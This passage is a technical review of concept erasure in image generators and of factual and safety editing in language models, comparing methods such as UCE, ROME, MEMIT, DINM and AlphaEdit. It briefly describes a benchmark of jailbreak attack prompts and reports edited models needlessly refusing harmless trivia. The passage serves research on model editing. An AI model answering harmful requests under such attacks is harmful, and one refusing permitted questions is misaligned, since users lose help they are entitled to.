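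SEE also tests for attribute leakage, in which a word meant for the erased object describes another object instead. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with "bench" erased drew a wooden bird. In the unedited model, CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of images. Erasure raised this to 52% with UCE and 61% with SPM, with the other methods in between. Some leakage may follow from any successful erasure, because once the bench is gone, "wooden" can only describe the bird. But this can't be the whole explanation, since SPM erased the least and leaked the most.

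### Why the same method gets different scores

UCE lowered accuracy by 2 points in EraseBench and by 25 in SEE. EraseBench tests only related concepts and SEE tests mostly unrelated ones, so the larger drop would be in EraseBench if damage were greater closer to the erased concept. Three other studies help to explain the gap: EMMA, the test by Bui and colleagues with five erased objects, and a study by Wang and colleagues, who derived the lower bound on collateral damage. Wang and colleagues also compared thirteen methods on neighbours and on unrelated controls, scaling the preservation scores so that the unedited model gets 100.

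| Test of UCE | Objects erased at once | Target still recognised | Similar objects, before and after | Other objects, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseBench | 1 | 42% | 85.0, 82.7 | – |
| EMMA | 1 | 17% | 94.5, 86.0 | 94.4, 93.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 19% | 100, 88.6 | 100, 99.3 |
| SEE | 1 | 30% | – | 92.2, 66.9 (near and far together) |
| Bui and colleagues | 5 | 0% | – | 97.6, 49.5 |

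EMMA and SEE use the same objects and the same base model, so neither the objects nor the model can explain why UCE lost 1 point in EMMA and 25 in SEE. The gap isn't specific to UCE, since ESD lost 7 points on random objects in EMMA and 38 in SEE, and MACE lost 3 and 37. A faulty detector is also unlikely to be the cause, because SEE used four detectors and their scores for UCE were within 3 points of each other.

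The remaining differences are the prompts and what counts as a correct image. EMMA's prompts for kept objects name only the object, as in "an image of a bicycle", whereas 63 of SEE's 64 prompts per object include attributes. SEE's detectors also seem to check for the whole phrase, so a green chair would count as a failure for "blue chair". Some of SEE's targets are also phrases, such as "blue couch", that share words with the prompts to be kept. SEE therefore measures damage to the link between attributes and objects as well as to the objects themselves. This may not explain the whole gap, because the unedited model's score of 92% is surprisingly high under such a strict rule, given how often that model put attributes on the wrong object.

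The edits also varied in strength. EraseBench replaced each target with an empty prompt, while EMMA used an unrelated concept, and the celebrity tests had already shown that UCE depends heavily on its settings. These results suggest that erasing a single object with UCE causes a loss of about 1 point on plain requests for unrelated objects and 2 to 11 points on plain requests for similar objects. The loss may be much larger on detailed requests.

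### Which concepts suffer

*Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how erasing one concept damages others. Erasing "nudity" lowered the CLIP scores of images for "person", "women" and "men" but hardly affected "garbage truck" or "bamboo". Erasing "garbage truck" affected "boat", "car" and "bus" instead.

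They then compared the original and edited models' outputs for every entry in the text encoder's vocabulary. Erasing "nudity" changed the outputs for "women" and "men" much more than those for neutral prompts such as "a photo" and the empty prompt, which were in the middle of the range. Protecting "person" preserved other concepts much better than protecting a neutral prompt did.

Bui and colleagues (2025) measured the damage more systematically, using 25 classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one class at a time and generated 500 images of every class. Most of the damage stayed within the erased class's own group. Erasing class A could also harm class B more than erasing B harmed A.

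The exceptions to the pattern were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells), which the model drew worse whatever the team erased, even "Taylor Swift" or "Van Gogh". Before editing, it had drawn them recognisably only about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other classes. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two exceptions were "bell cote" and "projector", which that model also drew poorly before editing. How well a model draws a concept before editing can thus matter as much as the concept's distance from the erased one. EraseBench would miss this kind of damage because it excludes concepts that the models struggled to draw.

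The damage also spreads when an edit has several targets. In the five-target test, ESD and UCE each lost more than 40 points on the five objects to be kept, even though the ten objects in the test have little in common (they include a fish, a church and a golf ball).

Painting styles seem less separate from one another than objects are. In EMMA, erasing one style with ESD lowered recognition of similar styles from 68.7% to 20.0% and of randomly chosen styles from 67.5% to 31.3%. MACE did much better, at 58.1% and 62.4% respectively. ESD also moved the model's images for "a person" closer to its images of men than to its images of women, a side effect that tests on neighbouring objects would not reveal.

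Wang and colleagues found the clearest contrast between concepts near the target and concepts far from it. ESD kept 80.6% of the original accuracy on neighbours and 97.0% on controls, while AdvUnlearn kept 71.5% and 99.4%. STEREO kept 32% on neighbours when the target was "castle" but only 2% when it was "dog", which is consistent with their estimates of how much each target overlaps with other concepts.

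Part of that trend depends on which concepts count as neighbours. The neighbours for "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", which a successful erasure of dogs should also remove. EraseBench treats "puppy" as a paraphrase. The overlap estimates have the same problem. For "horse" the estimate is 0.81, and "mare" alone accounts for 0.78. The contrast between neighbours and controls is probably real, since EMMA and SEE also show more damage near the target, but these figures overstate the harm to concepts someone would want to keep.

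### Choosing a nearby replacement

Bui and colleagues also tested which replacement concept, or anchor, does the least damage. They compared seven anchors for one target in each of their five groups. A synonym did the least damage but left the target largely in place. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A broader category, such as "dog" for "English springer", still harmed related breeds. In all five groups, the best choice was a close relative that wasn't a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel".

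The paper's method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), automates this choice. During training, it searches the 100 concepts whose text vectors are closest to the target's. It looks for a blend of them whose output differs from the model's current output for the target and has been disturbed most by the edit. It then trains the target towards that blend and penalises further changes to the blend's output.

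The table shows the five-target test in full. For the recognition rates, an object counts as present if it is among the classifier's top five predictions. Adversarial Preservation, the 2024 method from Bui and colleagues, repeatedly finds the concept that the edit has changed most and protects it.

| Method | Erased objects recognised | Kept objects recognised | FID on captions | CLIP score on captions |
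|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.6% | 97.6% | 16.1 | 26.4 |
| ESD | 11.1% | 56.1% | 17.9 | 24.5 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 49.5% | 19.1 | 21.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 3.2% | 66.5% | 16.6 | 25.8 |
| MACE | 2.4% | 72.8% | 16.9 | 24.9 |
| Adversarial Preservation | 3.9% | 79.9% | 16.3 | 26.1 |
| AGE | 4.3% | 95.6% | 16.1 | 26.0 |

AGE lost only 2 points on the kept objects and erased its targets nearly as thoroughly as most rivals did. But because the ten objects are so different, this test doesn't measure the effect on close neighbours. The evidence for those comes from the experiment with hand-picked replacements. AGE's advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it kept 83.4%, compared with 75.5% for ESD and 98.2% for the unedited model.

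A small test in EraseBench seems to contradict this. Amara and colleagues replaced Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", and found no consistent improvement in related images. But both replacements are broad categories, which also worked poorly for Bui and colleagues.

Using a nearby replacement didn't weaken the erasure of nudity in AGE's own test, even though the model then draws something close to the harmful target. The search passed through concepts such as "model", "drawing" and "toy", and a detector found exposed body parts in 1.5% of the images, compared with 2.4% for ESD.

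### Missing methods and newer models

EraseBench, SEE and EMMA cover only Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, and none includes a null-space method such as SPEED. The thirteen methods that Wang and colleagues compared do not include one either. These benchmarks therefore do not provide an independent measurement of how null-space edits affect unlisted neighbours. *eval-unlearn* (2026) could help fill this gap. It runs fine-tuning, closed-form and generation-time methods on a common base model, scores them with nine measures, and lets other researchers add their methods to a public leaderboard.

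Wang and colleagues ran the main test of neighbours on newer models, though only with ESD and three targets. On SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, ESD kept 91% of the accuracy on neighbours of "cat", 85% for "castle" and 77% for "dog". On FLUX, it kept only 36% to 41% of the accuracy on neighbours but 95% to 99% on unrelated controls. They found no measurable overlap between these concepts in the vectors from FLUX's T5 text encoder, so the overlap may arise inside the image network.

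Most other tests on newer models come from the teams that built the methods, and several rely on captions. Jiang and colleagues used captions to assess Z-Erase's effect on general ability, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measured general ability on Stable Diffusion 3 with the CLIP score on 200 captions. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, tested other concepts when they applied their rotation to FLUX.1 dev, and reported that the rotation preserved those concepts well.

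Erasing a concept by projection can also affect unrelated concepts. *HOSE* (2026), which erases concepts using orthogonal subspaces, reports that removing "tench", a freshwater fish, also lowered detection of unrelated classes.

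## Experiments on how local factual edits are in language models

Researchers have measured the side effects of factual edits more thoroughly than those of any other change to a single response in a language model. Each edit has a clear target, such as the city where a building stands, and should leave thousands of other known facts unchanged, so a tester can count how many the model gets wrong afterward. Most of the experiments used open models of at most 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Many deliberately inserted false facts, because a model that gives the false answer after the edit almost certainly got it from the edit.

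### Writing a fact into a matrix

Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known early editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022. To find where a model recalls a fact, they first had it complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. In a second run, they added noise to the subject's name, so the model usually got the city wrong. In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. In GPT-2 XL, restoring activations at the end of the prompt had a large effect, as expected. A less obvious second peak appeared at the last token of the subject's name, mostly due to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

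ROME then edits one of those layers. The key k is the layer's average response to the subject's name after a variety of short random texts. The value v is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. An optimiser searches for v, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the sum of qqᵀ over a sample of keys q from Wikipedia text. This gives W′k = v exactly, and of all the matrices that do so, it changes the outputs for the sampled keys least. But, as with Unified Concept Editing in image models, the outputs for other keys still move towards the new value, and those for keys that overlap most with the edited one move furthest.

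Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to edit thousands of facts at once. Their editor, MEMIT, uses the soft-penalty formula that AlphaEdit later started from. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) derives both ROME and MEMIT from one objective, except that ROME has to match the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model), editing them from lowest to highest and recomputing the keys after each one.

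### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with test prompts. One of their examples makes the physicist Pierre Curie a medical man. Three scores describe such an edit:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the true one. Here, "medicine" must beat "physics" after "Pierre Curie's area of work is".
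- Generalisation is the same score on reworded prompts, such as "Pierre Curie's expertise is in the field of".
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer still beats the new one. Robert Millikan, another physicist, should stay in physics.

| Model | Edit | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
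| | ROME, one fact | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | Fine-tuning, one fact | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes, one fact | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| | ROME, one fact | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| | ROME, 10,000 facts in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT, 10,000 facts at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

By these scores, a single ROME edit is quite local. It lowers specificity by 3 or 4 points, whereas plain fine-tuning ruins most of the neighbouring answers in GPT-J. Limiting the weight changes during fine-tuning preserves those answers about as well as ROME does, but then the edit often fails when the prompt is reworded. With MEMIT, specificity fell by about 10 points after 10,000 edits.

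An editor can also score well on specificity because its edits had little effect. MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes, scored 83.0 on specificity after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, but its efficacy was 15.7, almost the same as with no edits. The specificity score can also miss large changes. If the probability of the true answer falls from 90% to 20%, the edit still passes as long as the new answer's probability stays below 20%.

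Specificity also doesn't measure an edit's effects on longer text. GPT-2 XL continued "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" with Marie Curie and radiation research before ROME's edit, and with the surgeon Joseph Lister after it. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's less fluent than those from the model fine-tuned with limited weight changes. The automatic fluency score, which measures repetition, was nearly the same for both.

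### Does finding the fact help to confine the edit?

ROME's success suggested that a fact is stored in a specific place in the network, and that an edit there can leave everything else unchanged. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce correctly. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and checked whether the edit worked best where the restoration test had located the fact.

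Hase and colleagues found that a test of where a model stores a fact barely helped predict how well an edit to a given layer would work. For many facts, the test pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet edits within that range still succeeded. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the test's result raised this only to 94.8%. The pattern was the same when they scored edits by their effect on neighbouring subjects. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact separately from everything else.

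### Other facts about the same subject

CounterFact's specificity test keeps the question and changes the subject. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also tests edits by keeping the subject and changing the question, and finds much more damage. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, checks facts within two steps of the edited one. One example gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Carminowe's siblings should then include Prince, and so should the siblings of anyone who shares all his parents. The model should also name Carminowe when asked about the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson or of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Other answers should stay the same, such as those about who Prince's mother is and whether Tyka Nelson is his sister.

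After edits to GPT-2 XL, the model still gave the right answer about other facts on the edited subject that should not have changed, such as Prince's mother, in only 37.6% of cases with ROME and 39.1% with MEMIT. Cohen and colleagues used only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so both methods lost more than 60% of the correct answers. ROME's specificity on CounterFact was higher, at 75.4, partly because CounterFact only compares two probabilities, while RippleEdits requires the model to write out the right answer. But ROME also did badly on the larger, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, where only 20.6% of such answers survived edits to well-known subjects.

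ROME's choice of key probably contributes. Averaging over random texts makes the key match the subject's name whatever comes before it, so the altered value can affect the answer to any question about that subject. ROME optimises the value for one question, and only the penalty on "The Space Needle is a" protects the answers to the others. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) offers a broader explanation, that unwanted changes come mainly from correlations in the model's internal representations. These correlations need not match the relations a person would see between the facts.

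After an edit, models often failed to draw the conclusions that follow from the new fact. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, the model drew the right logical conclusions in 53.8% of cases for randomly chosen subjects, but in only 5.5% for well-known ones, which have more facts connected to them. They also read 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits. The model gave its old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and wrote something wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%. Most failures were therefore new errors rather than old answers.

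Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. With the prompt, LLaMA kept 78.0% of the answers it should have kept about well-known subjects, compared with 20.6% when ROME edited its weights. More than a fifth of these answers still changed with the prompt, which left the weights intact, so not all collateral damage comes from overlapping keys in an edited matrix.

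More recent evidence is limited. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 RippleEdits cases on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and on two conventional models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. The masked diffusion models did as well as the conventional ones or better. But each score covers only successful edits, which numbered between 18 and 99 depending on the condition, and the paper warns against comparing scores without accounting for this. The same caution applies to comparisons between editing methods in the original study, which also excluded failed edits.

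### Damage that locality scores miss

A single edit can occasionally destroy a model's general ability. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied each CounterFact edit separately to the original model. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and counted a value above 1,000 as collapse. ROME caused collapse in 77 cases with GPT-2 XL, 85 with GPT-J and 21 with Llama2-7b. In the worst Llama2 case, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751. Accuracy on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 68% to 0.1%.

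The usual locality check can completely miss general damage to a model. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The model's perplexity rose to 6,275 and its answers to common-sense questions were close to guesswork, yet the edit got a perfect locality score of 1. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto and scored 0, although the model's perplexity did not change. Because the check uses a small sample of unrelated questions, it can easily miss damage or give too much weight to a single changed answer.

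These collapses are rare in a collection of more than 20,000 edits and don't show up in averages. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, most involved a subject that is a single common word at the start of the prompt. The weights changed far more in a collapsed Llama2 model than in a stable one. ROME's original code may be partly to blame, since it computed keys inconsistently and the same team later switched to a revised version for that reason. Edits to ordinary facts did much less harm. After 107 ROME edits in a row, Llama2's LAMBADA accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 68.1% before. Much longer sequences do more harm, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that performance on neighbouring facts kept getting worse as ROME and MEMIT edits accumulated.

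Reported efficacy scores have also been too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but here the average was 38.5%. Two testing practices explain most of the gap. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word while scoring its next prediction, so an early mistake can't lead to further ones. The other is cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer, which can hide later errors. For example, when one edited model could write freely, it gave "April 1st" as required but then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

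Inflated efficacy also makes an edit look more selective than it is. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, is an extreme case. After 1,000 edits it left every unrelated answer unchanged but corrected only about 2% of its targets. Average locality across all six editors was 21.3% at that point. After single edits, locality was consistently good, but Yang and colleagues measured it with questions unrelated to the edit. For example, they tested an edit about a photographer's husband with a question about a clock tower in London. Meng and colleagues had already found that such distant questions are an insensitive test.

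### What should stay the same when a fact changes?

All these tests assume that someone knows which answers an edit should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that often nobody does. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should take in new information. If Obama and Trudeau turn out to be compatriots, it is unclear whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should affect the probability that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much. It is harder still to say what the Apollo missions would have brought home if the moon were made of cheese.

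An edit that changes one answer and nothing else can make a model incoherent. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to a team in another country, the model should probably change his country of residence too, but a test that rewards unchanged answers would penalise that. Hase and colleagues wanted a case where the right answers were known, so they trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world. Some facts in that world make others more likely. For example, someone with a degree from a school of architecture is more likely to be an architect. After they edited facts in the model, its probabilities for related facts consistently differed from those given by an exact Bayesian calculation.

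Someone who only wants a narrow change in behaviour can reply that the model isn't responsible for coherence. Hase and colleagues describe a view of this kind, which treats a language model as a database that has no aim to be consistent, so the people who filled it are responsible for any contradictions. Hase and colleagues doubt that this view fits chat models, because developers train those, at least to some extent, to give truthful and consistent answers.

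The reply works better for refusals than for facts. A developer who makes a model refuse to explain how to counterfeit money isn't telling it anything new about money, so none of its other answers have to change to stay consistent. The edit still needs a boundary that includes the same request when it is reworded or hidden inside a story, and excludes a question about how shops detect forged notes. Cohen and colleagues generated their tests from a knowledge graph, but nobody can derive this boundary from one.

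### Editing a model to make it safer

ROME and MEMIT need a subject whose key they can edit, and harmful requests often don't have one. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests editors on moral judgements, instead uses the last token of the phrase that describes the action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, did not use a subject at all. They built a benchmark, SafeEdit, from 540 harmful questions, in nine categories, and 48 attack prompts designed to get a model to answer such questions. They also proposed an editor, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring).

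DINM needs one attack with a safe and an unsafe response. It finds the layer where the model's activations for the two responses differ most, and trains one feed-forward matrix there for a few steps to make the safe response more likely. A penalty discourages any change in the answer to one ordinary question. DINM also ends every user's request with an added instruction to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

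The edit's effect reached well beyond its single example. Four kinds of test used new questions, new attack prompts or both, or removed the attack prompt. Averaged over these tests, the share of safe responses rose from 47.3% to 96.8% on Mistral-7B and from 43.5% to 86.7% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The table uses the hardest test, which combines a new question with a new attack prompt. The other columns give accuracy on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), overlap with reference summaries of news articles, and a fluency score that falls when text is repetitive.

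| Model | Version | Safe responses | TriviaQA | Summaries | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Unedited | 48.7% | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.34 |
| | DINM | 93.6% | 47.5 | 13.0 | 4.58 |
| | Weight edit only | 60.6% | 50.6 | 17.6 | 4.65 |
| | Instruction only | 74.8% | 40.8 | 13.3 | 5.89 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Unedited | 21.2% | 55.2 | 22.3 | 6.66 |
| | DINM | 77.5% | 53.4 | 20.2 | 5.28 |
| | Weight edit only | 52.2% | 54.3 | 21.9 | 5.91 |
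| | Instruction only | 55.3% | 52.3 | 21.0 | 6.58 |

Wang and colleagues call the effect on general ability relatively minor, and their breakdown suggests that the weight edit caused little of it. Without the added instruction, the edit lowered TriviaQA scores by less than 1 point in either model and hardly worsened summaries. The instruction goes into every request, harmful or not, and on its own it lowered Mistral's TriviaQA score by 10 points. The weight edit alone was more local than the edit combined with the instruction, but it gave much weaker protection.

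Fluency fell mainly because of the weight edit. Wang and colleagues measured it on responses to attacks, so the drop isn't strictly a side effect on other inputs, and some of it may only reflect similar refusals. But they also found that DINM tends to produce repetitive text. The penalty meant to protect ordinary answers made little difference, perhaps because the protected set contained only one question. Removing the penalty lowered Mistral's TriviaQA score by 1.5 points and raised LLaMA2's by 1.4.

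The choice of layer mattered more. When DINM edited a randomly chosen layer instead, its average success against attacks fell from 96.6% to 67.9% on Mistral, and LLaMA2's TriviaQA score fell from 53.4 to 45.3. This is consistent with the GPT-J experiment, where the layer also mattered a great deal but the restoration test didn't help choose it.

Ordinary safety training did far more damage to Mistral than DINM did. In a separate comparison, Mistral's TriviaQA score fell from 51.2 to 10.3 after supervised training on safe responses, and to 6.1 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour safe responses over unsafe ones. After DINM it was 42.9. LLaMA2, which already had safety training, scored 54.6, 50.1 and 51.6 after the same three methods, respectively, so editing had no clear advantage on that model.

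Some of the points lost on Mistral were due to refusals. Edited models typically apologised and said they had no opinions or biases when asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court. SafeEdit measures such errors only on trivia and news summaries, which are very different from harmful requests. It has no set of harmless questions that resemble the attacks, which models are most likely to refuse by mistake.

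## Replications and long runs of null-space factual editing

The proof behind AlphaEdit covers one matrix and one list of protected keys, so experiments are needed to show how much of its guarantee holds in a whole language model. Several teams have rerun the method, some with as many as 10,000 edits in a row. Most of these tests use the false facts in CounterFact. Across the tests, AlphaEdit inserts facts reliably at first. The tests also show that neighbouring facts change from the start and that long runs can ruin the model.

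### AlphaEdit's own results

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each of three models, in batches of 100. The table compares AlphaEdit with MEMIT, which protects other facts only through a soft penalty.

| Model | Specificity before editing | MEMIT: efficacy | MEMIT: specificity | AlphaEdit: efficacy | AlphaEdit: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 89.5 | 65.7 | 51.6 | 98.9 | 67.9 |
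| GPT-J | 83.1 | 98.6 | 63.6 | 99.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5 | 94.7 | 60.5 | 99.5 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on both scores in every model, but it still affected neighbouring facts. In LLaMA3-8B, specificity fell by 21.6 points, about a quarter of its starting value. One edit in CounterFact changes the location of Acolman, a municipality in Mexico, to Poland. The neighbours in that test include Guadalajara and Cancun, which the edited model should still place in Mexico.

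The team's other tests did not detect this damage. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, LLaMA3-8B's specificity went from 31.9 to 32.6. ZsRE measures specificity with questions whose answers should stay the same, but these questions are unrelated to the edit. For example, an edit about the network that first showed *Una Maid en Manhattan* is paired with a question about the Sahara desert. After 3,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B also did about as well as before on six general language tasks, including MMLU.

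### Why specificity can fall despite the proof

The guarantee applies only to keys that the protected sample covers, and the key for Guadalajara may not be one of them. Fang and colleagues found evidence that coverage matters: when they built the projector from a tenth of the usual sample, specificity in LLaMA3-8B dropped from 67.9 to 56.1, while efficacy dropped only from 98.9 to 95.2.

The proof also needs an exact projector, but AlphaEdit's is very loose because its eigenvalue cut-off is 0.01. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few dozen directions in LLaMA3-8B exceed this cut-off, so the projector is almost the identity matrix, which would leave every update unchanged. Removing the projector while keeping everything else the same hardly changed efficacy, generalisation or specificity in most of the settings tested.

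The model kept working mainly because of the penalty on the size of the update. All three scores collapsed when the penalty's weight was 0.00001 and largely recovered when it was 10.

A stricter projector makes the edits weaker. As Yang and colleagues lowered the cut-off, specificity rose but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. The directions the projector removed also carried information the edits needed.

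These findings are hard to reconcile with the test on sample size. If the projector contributes so little, building it from less data shouldn't lower specificity by 12 points. Neither paper resolves this. Switching the projector off tests its effect more directly, but the team that did so has a rival method to promote, FisherEdit. FisherEdit drops the projector and penalises changes to each weight according to how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. In LLaMA3-8B, its specificity was slightly higher than AlphaEdit's (75.7 against 73.3), and its efficacy was almost equal.

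### An independent rerun

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the released code on the original three models and got nearly the same main scores. On LLaMA3-8B, for example, efficacy was 99.3 and specificity was 69.0. They therefore reproduced both the success of the edits and the fall in specificity.

They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of five other models.

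| Model | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 15.3 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 46.4 | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 12.8 | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |

Both scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so chance is about 50. The edits worked almost perfectly on Qwen2.5-3B, which lost only 4 points of specificity. Phi-3 and Gemma-2 ended up near chance.

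The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about editing because the unedited model was already near chance on this test. After "The capital of France is", it gave "Berlin" a slightly higher probability than "Paris". Both probabilities were tiny, although the model wrote accurate text when it could continue freely. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that AlphaEdit edits the wrong place in Phi-3 because the model's design merges several attention and feed-forward matrices. They have not checked this by tracing the model's activations.

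Suresh and Hariharan give a more specific explanation for Gemma-2. AlphaEdit assumes that a change in the feed-forward layer's output is added directly to the running sum that later layers read. Gemma-2 first rescales that output according to its overall size, so the change that arrives isn't the one AlphaEdit calculated. This could well explain why the edits missed their targets, though the paper leaves open whether rescaling is the only cause. Rescaling can't by itself break an exact guarantee, because an output that stays the same before rescaling also stays the same after it.

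### Up to 10,000 edits

Fang and colleagues tested general ability up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 and tested the model after every 1,000. The table gives some of their F1 scores for LLaMA3-8B, where 1 is perfect. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. XSTest mixes unsafe requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound dangerous, which it should answer.

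| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

These edits were unrelated to safety, but between the 5,000th and 6,000th edit the model lost its ability to tell requests it should refuse from requests it should answer. Its F1 score, averaged over the two kinds of prompt, was 0.33, roughly what a model gets by treating every prompt the same way. Whether the edited model refused everything, answered everything or wrote nonsense can't be determined from the score. Its BoolQ performance collapsed in the same interval, so the loss of refusal looks like part of a general breakdown. The other three models in the long runs scored only about 0.4 on XSTest before any edits, so they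 had little calibrated refusal to lose.

The smaller LLaMA3.2-3B broke down much earlier. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000. Its efficacy on CounterFact was still 97.5% after 2,000 edits, so measuring efficacy alone would have missed the decline. Suresh and Hariharan had to choose which layers to edit in this model themselves, and a poor choice may have partly contributed to the result.

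In the long runs, CounterFact efficacy after 5,000 edits was between 48% and 49% in all four models, no better than chance, but by 10,000 edits it had risen to 69.4% in LLaMA3-8B and 97.8% in GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may run out of free directions at around 5,000, and they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

The other evidence suggests an artefact. After 5,000 edits, GPT-J judged whether film reviews were positive as well as it had before editing (0.77, compared with 0.75), which would be surprising if the model had collapsed. Liu and colleagues also ran AlphaEdit on GPT-J and found no such dip. On a stricter test, they measured efficacy of 95.9% after 5,000 edits and 82.6% after 10,000. LLaMA3-8B, too, did fairly well on MMLU and XSTest when its efficacy was at chance.

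The 10,000-edit score for LLaMA3-8B has better support. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured 66.8% efficacy and 51.8% specificity for AlphaEdit after the same number of edits, and Suresh and Hariharan measured 69.4% and 52.9%.

### The problem with generated text

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce one part of Fang and colleagues' results, a score for how closely an edited model's writing about a subject matches a Wikipedia text about the new answer. Fang and colleagues reported 32.4 for LLaMA3-8B. Suresh and Hariharan got 3.4, and their edited models wrote incoherent text.

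The unedited LLaMA3-8B also scored much lower in the rerun than in the original paper (3.6 versus 24.1), which points to a fault in the test. Suresh and Hariharan traced it to the released code for generating text, which can misalign prompts of different lengths in a batch. When they used a standard generator and ran one prompt at a time, the unedited model's scores moved closer to the published ones, but the edited models still scored low and produced incoherent text.

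AlphaEdit may therefore damage a model's writing in a way that comparing two probabilities can't detect. The results from Lyu and colleagues make this less likely. They got a score of 32.9 for LLaMA3.2-3B after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the rerun got 1.8. The samples Fang and colleagues printed are also fluent, though not always sensible. In one, after an edit that moved Lower Assam from India to Romania, GPT-2 XL described Bari as the capital of Romania.

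### Measured leakage

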